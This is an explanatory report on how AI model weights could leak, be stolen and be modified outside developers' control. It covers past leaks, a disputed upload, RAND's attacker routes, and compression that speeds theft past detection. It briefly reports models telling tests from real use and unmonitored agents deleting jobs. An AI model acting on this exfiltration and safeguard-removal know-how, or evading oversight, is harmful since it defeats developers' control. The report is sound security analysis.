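# Whether AI model weights could leak and be modified outside controlled development

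## What are model weights, and what does someone with a copy have?

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets them through expensive training and stores them in a file. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can also train it further. Most developers of the strongest models therefore keep their weights private. People who work on AI safety worry that the weights of an advanced model could leak before anyone can reliably control what the model does. How serious a leak would be depends on what the file contains and what someone needs in order to use it.

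### How training produces the weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. An algorithm measures how wrong an output was, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size. Developers don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

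Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of material, and for text the usual task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of answering.

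Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, here ones that show the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a maths answer key, and adjusts the weights to make such outputs more likely. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes mostly from this stage.

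During training, the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at that point, so there is usually more than one version to protect. NVIDIA published pretrained, post-trained and compressed checkpoints of a single model with its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Moonshot published K2 from both before and after post-training. Someone with only a base checkpoint, saved before post-training, has most of the model's knowledge but little of the restraint that post-training adds.

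A checkpoint is ordinary data, so a computer can copy it like any other file. The copy is exact and the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. Unlike most files, weights cost far more to make than to copy. In its study of how to secure weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, none of which the holder of a copy has to pay.

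### Where a model's goals are

Older writing about advanced AI often described a machine with a separate component that set its goals, while the rest of the machine worked out how to achieve them. A typical example of such a component was a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. If AI were built this way, a developer would know to lock that component to protect the goals, and a thief would know to replace it to change them.

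Whatever goals a language model has today are spread across the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not held in a separate part, so anyone who copies the weights file copies the goals too. Nobody, including the developer, can read the goals directly from the file. Developers infer them by putting the model in many situations and watching what it does.

This inference is not very reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous tendency before release. Much of post-training also relies on human approval, which they call a flawed proxy for good conduct because it sometimes produces models that pander to their users. Some researchers instead analyse the model's internal computations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began doing this in 2025 to study a model's "intent",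 but such methods are still uncommon, and their value relative to ordinary testing is unproven.

"The model's goals" is therefore shorthand for a pattern that people have observed so far in the model's behavior. A copy of the model has the same pattern. If the holder trains the copy further, there is no component they can inspect for damage, so the only way to learn what has changed is to test the model again.

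### Which safeguards travel with a copy

Built-in safeguards are safe behaviors that the developer has trained into the weights. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, training against known tricks for getting around refusals, and "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge. External safeguards operate around the model and include filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of users for signs of misuse, account checks, and limits on what the model can access on a computer.

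External safeguards run as separate software on the developer's or host's machines, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, so a person with GPT-5's weights would not have ChatGPT. A copy of the weights does include the model's built-in safeguards, but they are stored as numbers that the new holder can change, and researchers have repeatedly removed them by further training.

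Controlled development means training, testing and use of a model under a developer who can monitor it, correct it and withdraw it. These powers depend on where the weights are. A developer can monitor conversations only if they pass through machines that it or its host runs. It can correct a hosted model for all users at once, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. The ability to withdraw a model is the hardest to regain. A site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take down a listing, which puts off many casual users, but copies on private disks remain.

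The term "controlled development" concerns only who has the means to intervene. A model can still behave badly under that control, and a copy outside it may sit unused on a drive for years.

### How a copy gets out

Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. Some of these services let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights, and the developer can watch what customers do. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download.

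Publication is a deliberate release, which companies announce like any other product launch. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights of its largest model by July 27, 2026. An accidental leak happens when a file gets out through a mistake by the developer or someone it trusted. Weight theft is unauthorised copying by outsiders, insiders or an AI system. If an approved recipient posts the file on purpose, the incident could be called either a leak or a theft. RAND counted one leading model that had certainly leaked by 2024 and a second that arguably had. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

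In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, producing new weights that reproduce some of the teacher's abilities without copying its weights file. This is often legitimate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used its own R1 model to train other models. But it also means that some of a model's abilities could spread even if its weights file were perfectly secure.

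### How big the file is

A model's file size is the number of weights, usually called parameters, times the space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format, and 0.5 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) per parameter.

This compression, called quantization, works by rounding the weights. It loses some accuracy, though developers have learned to keep the loss small. Moonshot AI publishes a later trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.6, at four bits from the start, according to its model card. Real files are somewhat larger than the calculated size. The cloud vendor Shadeform's *Model Guide* lists the four-bit weights of the closely related Kimi K2.5 at about 630 gigabytes of GPU memory. The extra size is probably due to some layers keeping more bits per number.

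Either version fits on storage that a person can carry. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer and 0.5 terabytes take a little over one. RAND argued in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. That is still partly true, but transferring a four-bit copy produces only a quarter as much traffic for a defender to notice.

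### What it takes to run it

A model runs quickly only when its weights are in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The usual server has eight GPUs. If they are NVIDIA H200s, each has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, by the supercomputing centre Discoverer. The 2-terabyte file is too big for that server, but the half-terabyte file fits, with room left for the working memory that each conversation needs, so Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* gives one such server as its standard example.

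The same calculation works for other models. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page about a model from the French developer Mistral, lists one server as enough at eight or four bits per parameter and several as necessary at sixteen. The sizes below, in terabytes, come from multiplying the number of parameters by the size of each. For comparison, an eight-H200 server has 1.13 terabytes of memory.

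| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 2.08 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.60 | 2.80 | 1.40 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is too big for the H200 server even at four bits per weight. Its model card lists a Dell machine with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips.

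All of these are "mixture-of-experts" models, which reduce computation by using only part of the network at a time. K2 has 384 blocks, called experts, in most of its layers and picks eight of them for each token, so it uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. This makes the model much cheaper to run in a data centre, but it helps less on a small machine because all the experts still have to be in memory. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* that the resources needed to run the model on such devices depended on total parameters rather than active ones, although they tested only one model on two devices.

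Someone without an H200 server can keep the less-used experts in ordinary memory, but the model will run more slowly. In one test that Moonshot AI cites, eight cheaper GPUs and two Intel processors produced about 24.5 tokens (roughly 18 words) a second while handling 48 requests at once.

Besides hardware, the holder needs the architecture, the layout that determines how the numbers fit together. Publishers of open weights supply it along with the code. A thief with a closed model's weights might not have it, but RAND considered this a minor barrier because the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

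### What it takes to fine-tune it

Light fine-tuning requires training relatively few numbers. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. Where the model has a matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A typical expert matrix in K2 is 7,168 by 2,048, or about 14.7 million numbers. A rank-8 correction, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, takes 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 73,728 numbers, about half a percent as many.

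Moonshot AI cites a run of this kind on the trillion-parameter K2.6 at about 45 tokens a second, using two NVIDIA 4090 gaming cards. The machine also had nearly 2 terabytes of memory, far more than any gaming PC. KTransformers, the software project behind the method, claims that 70 gigabytes of GPU memory and 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory are enough for a 671-billion-parameter model. These are the developers' own numbers, but they are plausible. At 45 tokens a second, a training set of one million tokens takes a little over six hours, and K2's 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 11,000 years.

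Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, needs much more memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its correction, and twelve for the records that the training algorithm keeps. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, which would take at least fifteen H200 servers, not counting working memory. Some algorithms use less memory, but still more than a workstation has.

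### Who could use a copy

A great many people could run a trillion-parameter model at small scale. A university group, a modest company or a criminal gang with some money could run one for its own members and retrain it lightly, using a rented server instead of buying one. A determined individual with one large-memory workstation could do the same slowly. A cloud provider renting out the server might notice something, but it would see far less of a customer's use than a model's developer sees when running the service itself.

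Running a model at large scale, such as for a public service or thousands of AI agents working around the clock, takes a data centre. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 H200 chips, or sixteen servers. A service with millions of users would need many times that. Few organisations other than cloud companies, large AI firms and governments have such capacity. Closed developers mostly do not publish the size of their best models, so a stolen one could need more hardware than any of these examples, though still only a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it.

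## Have weights leaked before, and were the copies ever recovered?

Model weights have leaked several times, and no owner is known to have recovered every copy. The clearest cases date from 2022 to 2024 and involve models that are small by today's standards. Most incidents since then have involved trade secrets, source code or temporary use of a model, though they are easy to mistake for weight leaks.

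### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI is a paid service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, intruders broke into the GitHub account that held its code and into other storage. A torrent (a set of files that users download from one another) that included the image model's weights soon appeared on the message board 4chan. In its notice of the break-in, NovelAI mentioned software and source code but not weights. People were quickly running the model at home, and hobbyists merged it into their own models. NovelAI had made the leaked model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download, so the intruders gained the company's extra training but not an entirely new ability.

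Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, a 4chan member posted a torrent of the files. The leak most likely came from an approved recipient, not a break-in. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major tech firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and people on 4chan were already claiming to run it on their own machines. Meta then asked websites to remove the files, which effectively confirmed they were genuine. It also said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023), and in July it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

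In the third case, an unknown account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face in late January 2024. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a private model from Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2. A watermark can help an owner identify whose copy leaked, but it can't recover the file. Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit the company. Other users converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits, which made them easier to fine-tune, and merged them with other models.

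In two of these cases, the developer had shared the files, and someone with access passed them on. NovelAI and Meta could not stop the copies from spreading, and Mistral made little effort to.

### What later incidents exposed

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account in 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The trade secrets concerned the chips, networking and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. They would help a rival build such a data centre, but they did not include model weights.

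In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. Anthropic had released a version with an extra file from which anyone could reconstruct the code, roughly half a million lines, and blamed human error in packaging. In the terms used earlier, the code is part of the system, not the model. Somebody who has it knows how Anthropic instructs Claude and connects it to tools, but still has to pay Anthropic to use Claude. The code also contained some internal names, one of which became important in November.

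In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. They did not have the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

One of two accounts of unauthorised access to Mythos that month comes from Bloomberg. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's story, members of a private Discord channel got in on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. They used the access of a contractor in the group and guessed the model's online location with information from a data breach at Mercor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and claimed to have access to other unreleased models. Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond an outside vendor's environment.

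The other account is Anthropic's own, in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the access ran through the vendor environment rather than Anthropic's main service, and that nobody accessed weights or customer data.

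The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve contractors, a vendor's environment, Mythos Preview and other models, all in the same month. The dates also fit, since two weeks from April 7 is April 21, and ETV Bharat was summarising Bloomberg's story by April 23. The outside tip could even have been a reporter's questions. But Bloomberg's source described a group that included one contractor, whereas Anthropic described several contractors and a stolen key. These could both be true, since a person might need the address and the key. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects Anthropic's account to Bloomberg's, so the match is an inference.

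### Has anyone confirmed a theft?

Outsiders broke into NovelAI, and its weights then circulated. This looks like an exception to the statement by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The statement could still be correct if it covers only general-purpose models, the subject of their report, or if a theft counts as confirmed only when the owner says the weights were stolen. The people who released LLaMA and Miqu without authorisation had, as far as anyone knows, received the files legitimately.

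With that qualification, the statement still appears to hold in early December 2026. The two Anthropic incidents that spring did not involve weights, and the year's most dramatic claim, the "Numbat" upload, remains unproven. The statement does not cover distillation campaigns.

The absence of known secret thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. People know about the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks because somebody posted the files publicly. A government or company that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The victim might not notice, or might stay silent to avoid alarming its customers and investors.

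The lack of reported thefts is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose the chance of a theft over some period is p, and the chance that the public would learn of it is r. If no theft is reported, the chance that one took place is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr). If p is 20% and r is 10%, the lack of reports lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 18%. If r is 90%, it lowers the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good measurement of r, but several known incidents suggest that it isn't close to 90%.

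Ding copied files for about a year, and Google found out only in late 2023. Anthropic discovered the contractors' access to Mythos only after a tip. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used for some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

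In another incident, described on ai.rud.is, AI agents worked unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. People found out because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Quietly copying a file would cause no such damage. None of these failures involved stolen weights, but they show that a well-funded developer can miss a serious problem for weeks or months.

The lack of public reports is evidence against some kinds of theft. A thief who wanted to boast, embarrass the developer or sell copies widely would have to reveal that the weights had leaked. So it is fairly safe to say that nobody has published the weights of a leading closed model in a form that others could verify. We can learn little from the public record about whether an intelligence service holds a private copy.

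### Testing a claimed leak: the Numbat upload

In November 2026, an anonymous account claimed to have published a checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model. The uploader, burner22, describes it in *numbat* as a model of about 14 trillion parameters from Anthropic's next "Mythos-class" training run, copied before pretraining had finished. The checkpoint supposedly fills 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. If genuine, it would be by far the most serious leak so far. The model's Hugging Face page gives reasons to believe the claim, but each of them is weak.

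burner22 points out that the name "numbat" appears in the leaked Claude Code source, in a comment about removing some text "when we launch numbat". That is decent evidence that Anthropic used the name for something. But the code had been public since March, so a forger could have picked up the name as easily as an insider. burner22 also argues that the design is what one would expect of such a model, which any informed forger would have made sure of.

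The remaining reasons are technical. burner22 says that the compressed numbers decode correctly and that the file sizes match the index. This would show only that the files are well formed, because a program could fill them with random numbers in the right format and pass the same checks. The two commands burner22 offers for verification show even less, since they only count the entries in the first file and print a total size from an index that burner22 supplied. Anyone could also write the training log and test results, which are just text and data files.

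The enormous size is also weak evidence that the weights are genuine. The maker of *vacuum-16t*, a joke model that consists entirely of zeros, explains on its page that Hugging Face counts parameters from the file headers, without reading the numbers themselves. The model has 16.5 trillion parameters and a declared size of 8.25 terabytes, but uploading it took only about 692 kilobytes of traffic because the site's software transfers identical blocks only once. A forger could make a less obvious fake by repeating a small set of realistic blocks instead of zeros.

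burner22 claims about 14 trillion parameters, but Hugging Face displays 6.8 trillion. This difference isn't evidence of forgery, because the file format can explain it. The files supposedly use NVFP4, a four-bit format with an additional eight-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, or 4.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7.72 terabytes would hold about 13.7 trillion parameters. Software usually packs two four-bit numbers into one byte, so a counter that treated each byte as one parameter would get about 6.9 trillion. These results are close to the claimed and displayed figures, but that doesn't show the files are authentic.

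Two other details are odd, though neither is impossible. burner22 calls the checkpoint "mid-pretraining" in one place and "pretraining-completion output" in another, but puts it at step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, or 93% of the way through. People do use such terms loosely. burner22 also says that Anthropic compressed the model to NVFP4 to test it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, although NVIDIA designed that format for its own chips. Software can unpack the numbers on other hardware.

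An outsider could test whether the upload contains trained weights by checking part of it for structure. A trained language model has a table that represents each token as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. Random data has no such pattern. The tester should also compare the table with those of open-weight models, since a forger might have copied it from one. A stronger test is to run the whole model on text written after the supposed leak and measure how well it predicts each next token. Filler data would fail this test, but few people can run it because 7.72 terabytes would take up nearly all the memory of seven eight-H200 servers.

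Good predictions would show that the model was capable, but not that it came from Anthropic. Testers usually look for a developer's habits in a model's answers, as users did with Miqu. burner22 says that this checkpoint has had no post-training, so those habits would mostly be missing. Anthropic could find out by comparing the files with its own checkpoints. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. Outsiders have no authentic Numbat hash to compare against, so they would have to trust what Anthropic told them.

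Download counts do not show whether an upload is genuine. burner22's upload shows 5,846 downloads in a month, but in the spring of 2026 a fake reached about 244,000 in under 18 hours and became Hugging Face's top trending model, probably because the attackers had inflated the count. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the fake copied a genuine OpenAI model's description almost word for word and carried software for stealing passwords and other data. Since burner22 also supplies code for loading the model, a careful tester would read the weights with independent software and not run that code.

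Judging by the evidence burner22 offers, a hoax is more likely than a leak. Someone with a working model of this size could have shown text it produces, or its predictions on passages readers chose, but the description contains neither.

### Why takedowns fail

After a genuine leak, the owner usually starts by asking websites to remove the files. Meta did this within days of the LLaMA leak. Hugging Face removed copies at its request, and later in March 2023 GitHub took down a project that helped people download the weights. Both companies complied quickly, but the weights remained available because the torrent did not depend on either of them.

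BitTorrent splits content into pieces and records a hash for each one. A user's software requests pieces from other users, checks each piece against its hash, and starts passing on the ones it already has. Every downloader can therefore become a new source, and users don't have to trust whoever sends a piece, because an altered piece fails the check. Users often find one another through a server called a tracker, but for most public torrents they can also use a directory that they maintain among themselves. Shutting down a tracker or deleting a link makes the files harder to find but doesn't remove any copies. To remove them all, the owner would have to identify every holder, in every country, including people who have gone offline.

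By late 2026 volunteers were using the same method to preserve open-weight models. One reason was Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes bloggers urging people to save their favourite models in case the site closed or restricted access. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, answered, "We're not going anywhere!" Volunteers had another reason to worry, because the site had removed at least one model, a modified version of GLM-5.3 that broke its content policy.

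One of the archives, LibreAGI, is a private tracker that people can join only by application or invitation. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, examines the tracker's public catalogue as of November 30. The catalogue listed 33 models totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were "abliterated", meaning that somebody had altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. All 33 matched the hashes or other fingerprints of the originals on Hugging Face, so they were exact copies of the published files. Nobody outside Anthropic can perform this kind of check on Numbat.

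The catalogue also contains the technical description that BitTorrent software uses to identify each set of files. If LibreAGI closed, somebody else could set up a tracker with the same descriptions, and members who still had the files could resume sharing them. A court order against the site would therefore not end the sharing. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) lists two more archives, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, which hold models from the Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and other families.

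These archives preserve models that their developers chose to publish. LibreAGI accepts only files that match a public Hugging Face listing under one of three permissive licences, so its rules would exclude a stolen model. But the same method would work without those rules, and the LLaMA torrent spread in 2023 without an organised archive.

A torrent link is useless once nobody online has the files, which often happens. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* therefore goes too far in promising links that "can never be taken down". LibreAGI's incentives reflect the problem, since members earn four times the basic credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains. All of the catalogue's originals were still on Hugging Face on December 1, so nobody has yet had to rely on the archive for them. An obscure model may well disappear through neglect, but the stolen weights of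 a famous one are much less likely to, because thousands of people would want to keep them.

Removing models from Hugging Face deters casual users only if the site does it thoroughly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

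An owner has the best chance of containing a leak before anyone posts the files, when there may be only one holder to find. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024 and seized his devices, but even a seizure like that can't rule out another copy.

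## How could a closed model's weights be taken?

Someone who wants a closed model's weights can break into the developer's systems, go through one of its suppliers, or recruit an employee with access. Spies and criminals use similar methods against any company. Weights are unusual mainly in their size, which makes them slow to copy out over a network, although compression removes some of that protection.

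### Who might try, and by what routes

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited earlier, lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. They included a route if they found a real case of it, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most experts who commented considered it new but likely.

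They also sorted attackers into five classes by what each could spend on one operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
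| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND estimated that a leading state can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful in class 5.

With the experts' help, the researchers then rated each route for each class, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The 38 routes fall into nine categories, and the table below gives the highest score in each.

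| Category | Routes | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws to run unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing or guessing login details | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defeating the access control system itself | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences, for example through a less secure copy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
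| Attacking AI software, or reconstructing the model from its outputs | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping, or reaching disconnected networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gaining physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using people inside the company | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For these scores, RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. If a theft takes three steps with a 70% chance each, the whole theft succeeds only about 34% of the time. But an attacker can try more than once, and five independent attempts with a 30% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one success.

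Amateurs never scored above 3, and scored that high only for exploiting flaws the victim had neglected to patch, tricking employees, and using exposed login details. Class 3 attackers had at least a 60% chance of success on 13 of the 38 routes, and the best-resourced states had more than an 80% chance on 20. By the scores, nine routes are realistic only for states, including armed break-ins and picking up stray signals from computer equipment, but RAND gives the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another.

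A developer has to defend against all of these routes, because strong protection against one doesn't block the others. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

The scores are rough summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed about states, physical access, suppliers and human spies. RAND warned that it might have underestimated states in particular, because many national security experts said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

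Some of the scores are probably also out of date. RAND gave a class 2 attacker only a 20–40% chance of finding and using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. With a model as good at this as Mythos Preview, a lone hacker would probably do better than RAND's experts expected in 2024.

### Insiders and suppliers

RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment. An insider usually has much less money and hacking skill but starts with access that a syndicate might spend months trying to get. Linwei Ding, for example, already had access to the Google files he copied. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

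Outsiders can also recruit insiders or force them to help. In RAND's ratings, class 3 attackers had a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery or extortion. Getting their own agent hired was much harder for them, with a score of 1, but the best-resourced states scored 5 both for this and for using leverage over the company as a whole.

Most of this analysis concerns foreign governments acting in secret. RAND acknowledges that a government willing to use legal or physical power against a developer on its own soil would be much harder to resist.

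An attacker can reach an AI developer through the equipment and services it gets from other companies, or through code in its software that outsiders wrote. If the attacker tampers with any of these, the developer may install the tampered version itself. RAND gave both routes a 4 for class 3 attackers and a 5 for states.

Other suppliers hold confidential information or have access to the developer's systems. Class 3 attackers scored only 2 for this route, but contractors used it to access Mythos Preview without permission. They did not reach the weights. The Miqu leak is a closer example, because a customer's employee leaked the weights themselves. When a customer runs a private model on its own machines, the safety of the weights depends on the customer's security.

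### Why size protects weights

Model weights are harder to take than many of a developer's other secrets. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study of the know-how behind AI models, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some technical insights. But nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and an intruder who reaches them over a network still has to send out an enormous file unnoticed.

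The time this takes is

time = file size / (compression × undetected outflow)

where compression is how many times smaller the thief makes the file, and undetected outflow is how much data the thief can send out each day without raising an alarm. Take the 2-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, and assume an outflow of 20 gigabytes a day. Without compression, the theft takes 2,000 / 20 = 100 days. With 16-fold compression it takes about 6 days, and with 100-fold compression it takes one.

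These ratios are relative to the 16-bit file. If the developer already stores the model at four bits, the thief starts with 0.5 terabytes, which takes 25 days to send. Compressing that file to one-sixteenth of the 16-bit size makes it only four times smaller.

A longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice. If their chance of detecting it each day is p, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. At 5% a day, a thief who needs 100 days has a 0.6% chance of success, while one who compresses the weights and needs only 6.25 days has a 73% chance. At 0.1% a day, even the 100-day theft succeeds 90% of the time. Compression therefore matters little if the developer hardly monitors its network, and a great deal if the monitoring is moderately good.

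Size offers little protection against someone with physical access, who can put the file on a portable drive and walk out with it.

### How far can a thief compress a model?

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and they can only shrink a model so far before it stops running well. A thief can accept a file that doesn't work until someone unpacks and repairs it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller a file could get if it didn't have to work right away.

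Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest pattern from a limited list, so the file mostly records which pattern goes where. The method can repeat this on the remaining errors, which makes the copy more accurate but the file larger. After unpacking the weights, the researchers briefly trained the model to restore some of the lost quality.

They ran their main tests on two small open-weight Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%.

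| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold compression based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold. At that size, the model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, while AQLM, a leading method for ordinary compression, reduced its scores to chance level. A model with random weights still scored at chance after the same repair training, so the training did not simply teach the model the answers.

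The exam score understates how much the model got worse. The researchers also used log loss to measure how well it predicted ordinary web text (lower is better). At 1.15 bits, log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, meaning the model was about 1.5 times as uncertain about each next token.

The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with one billion for the smaller model, which may explain much of the difference. At 3 bits per weight, the new method was no better than AQLM.

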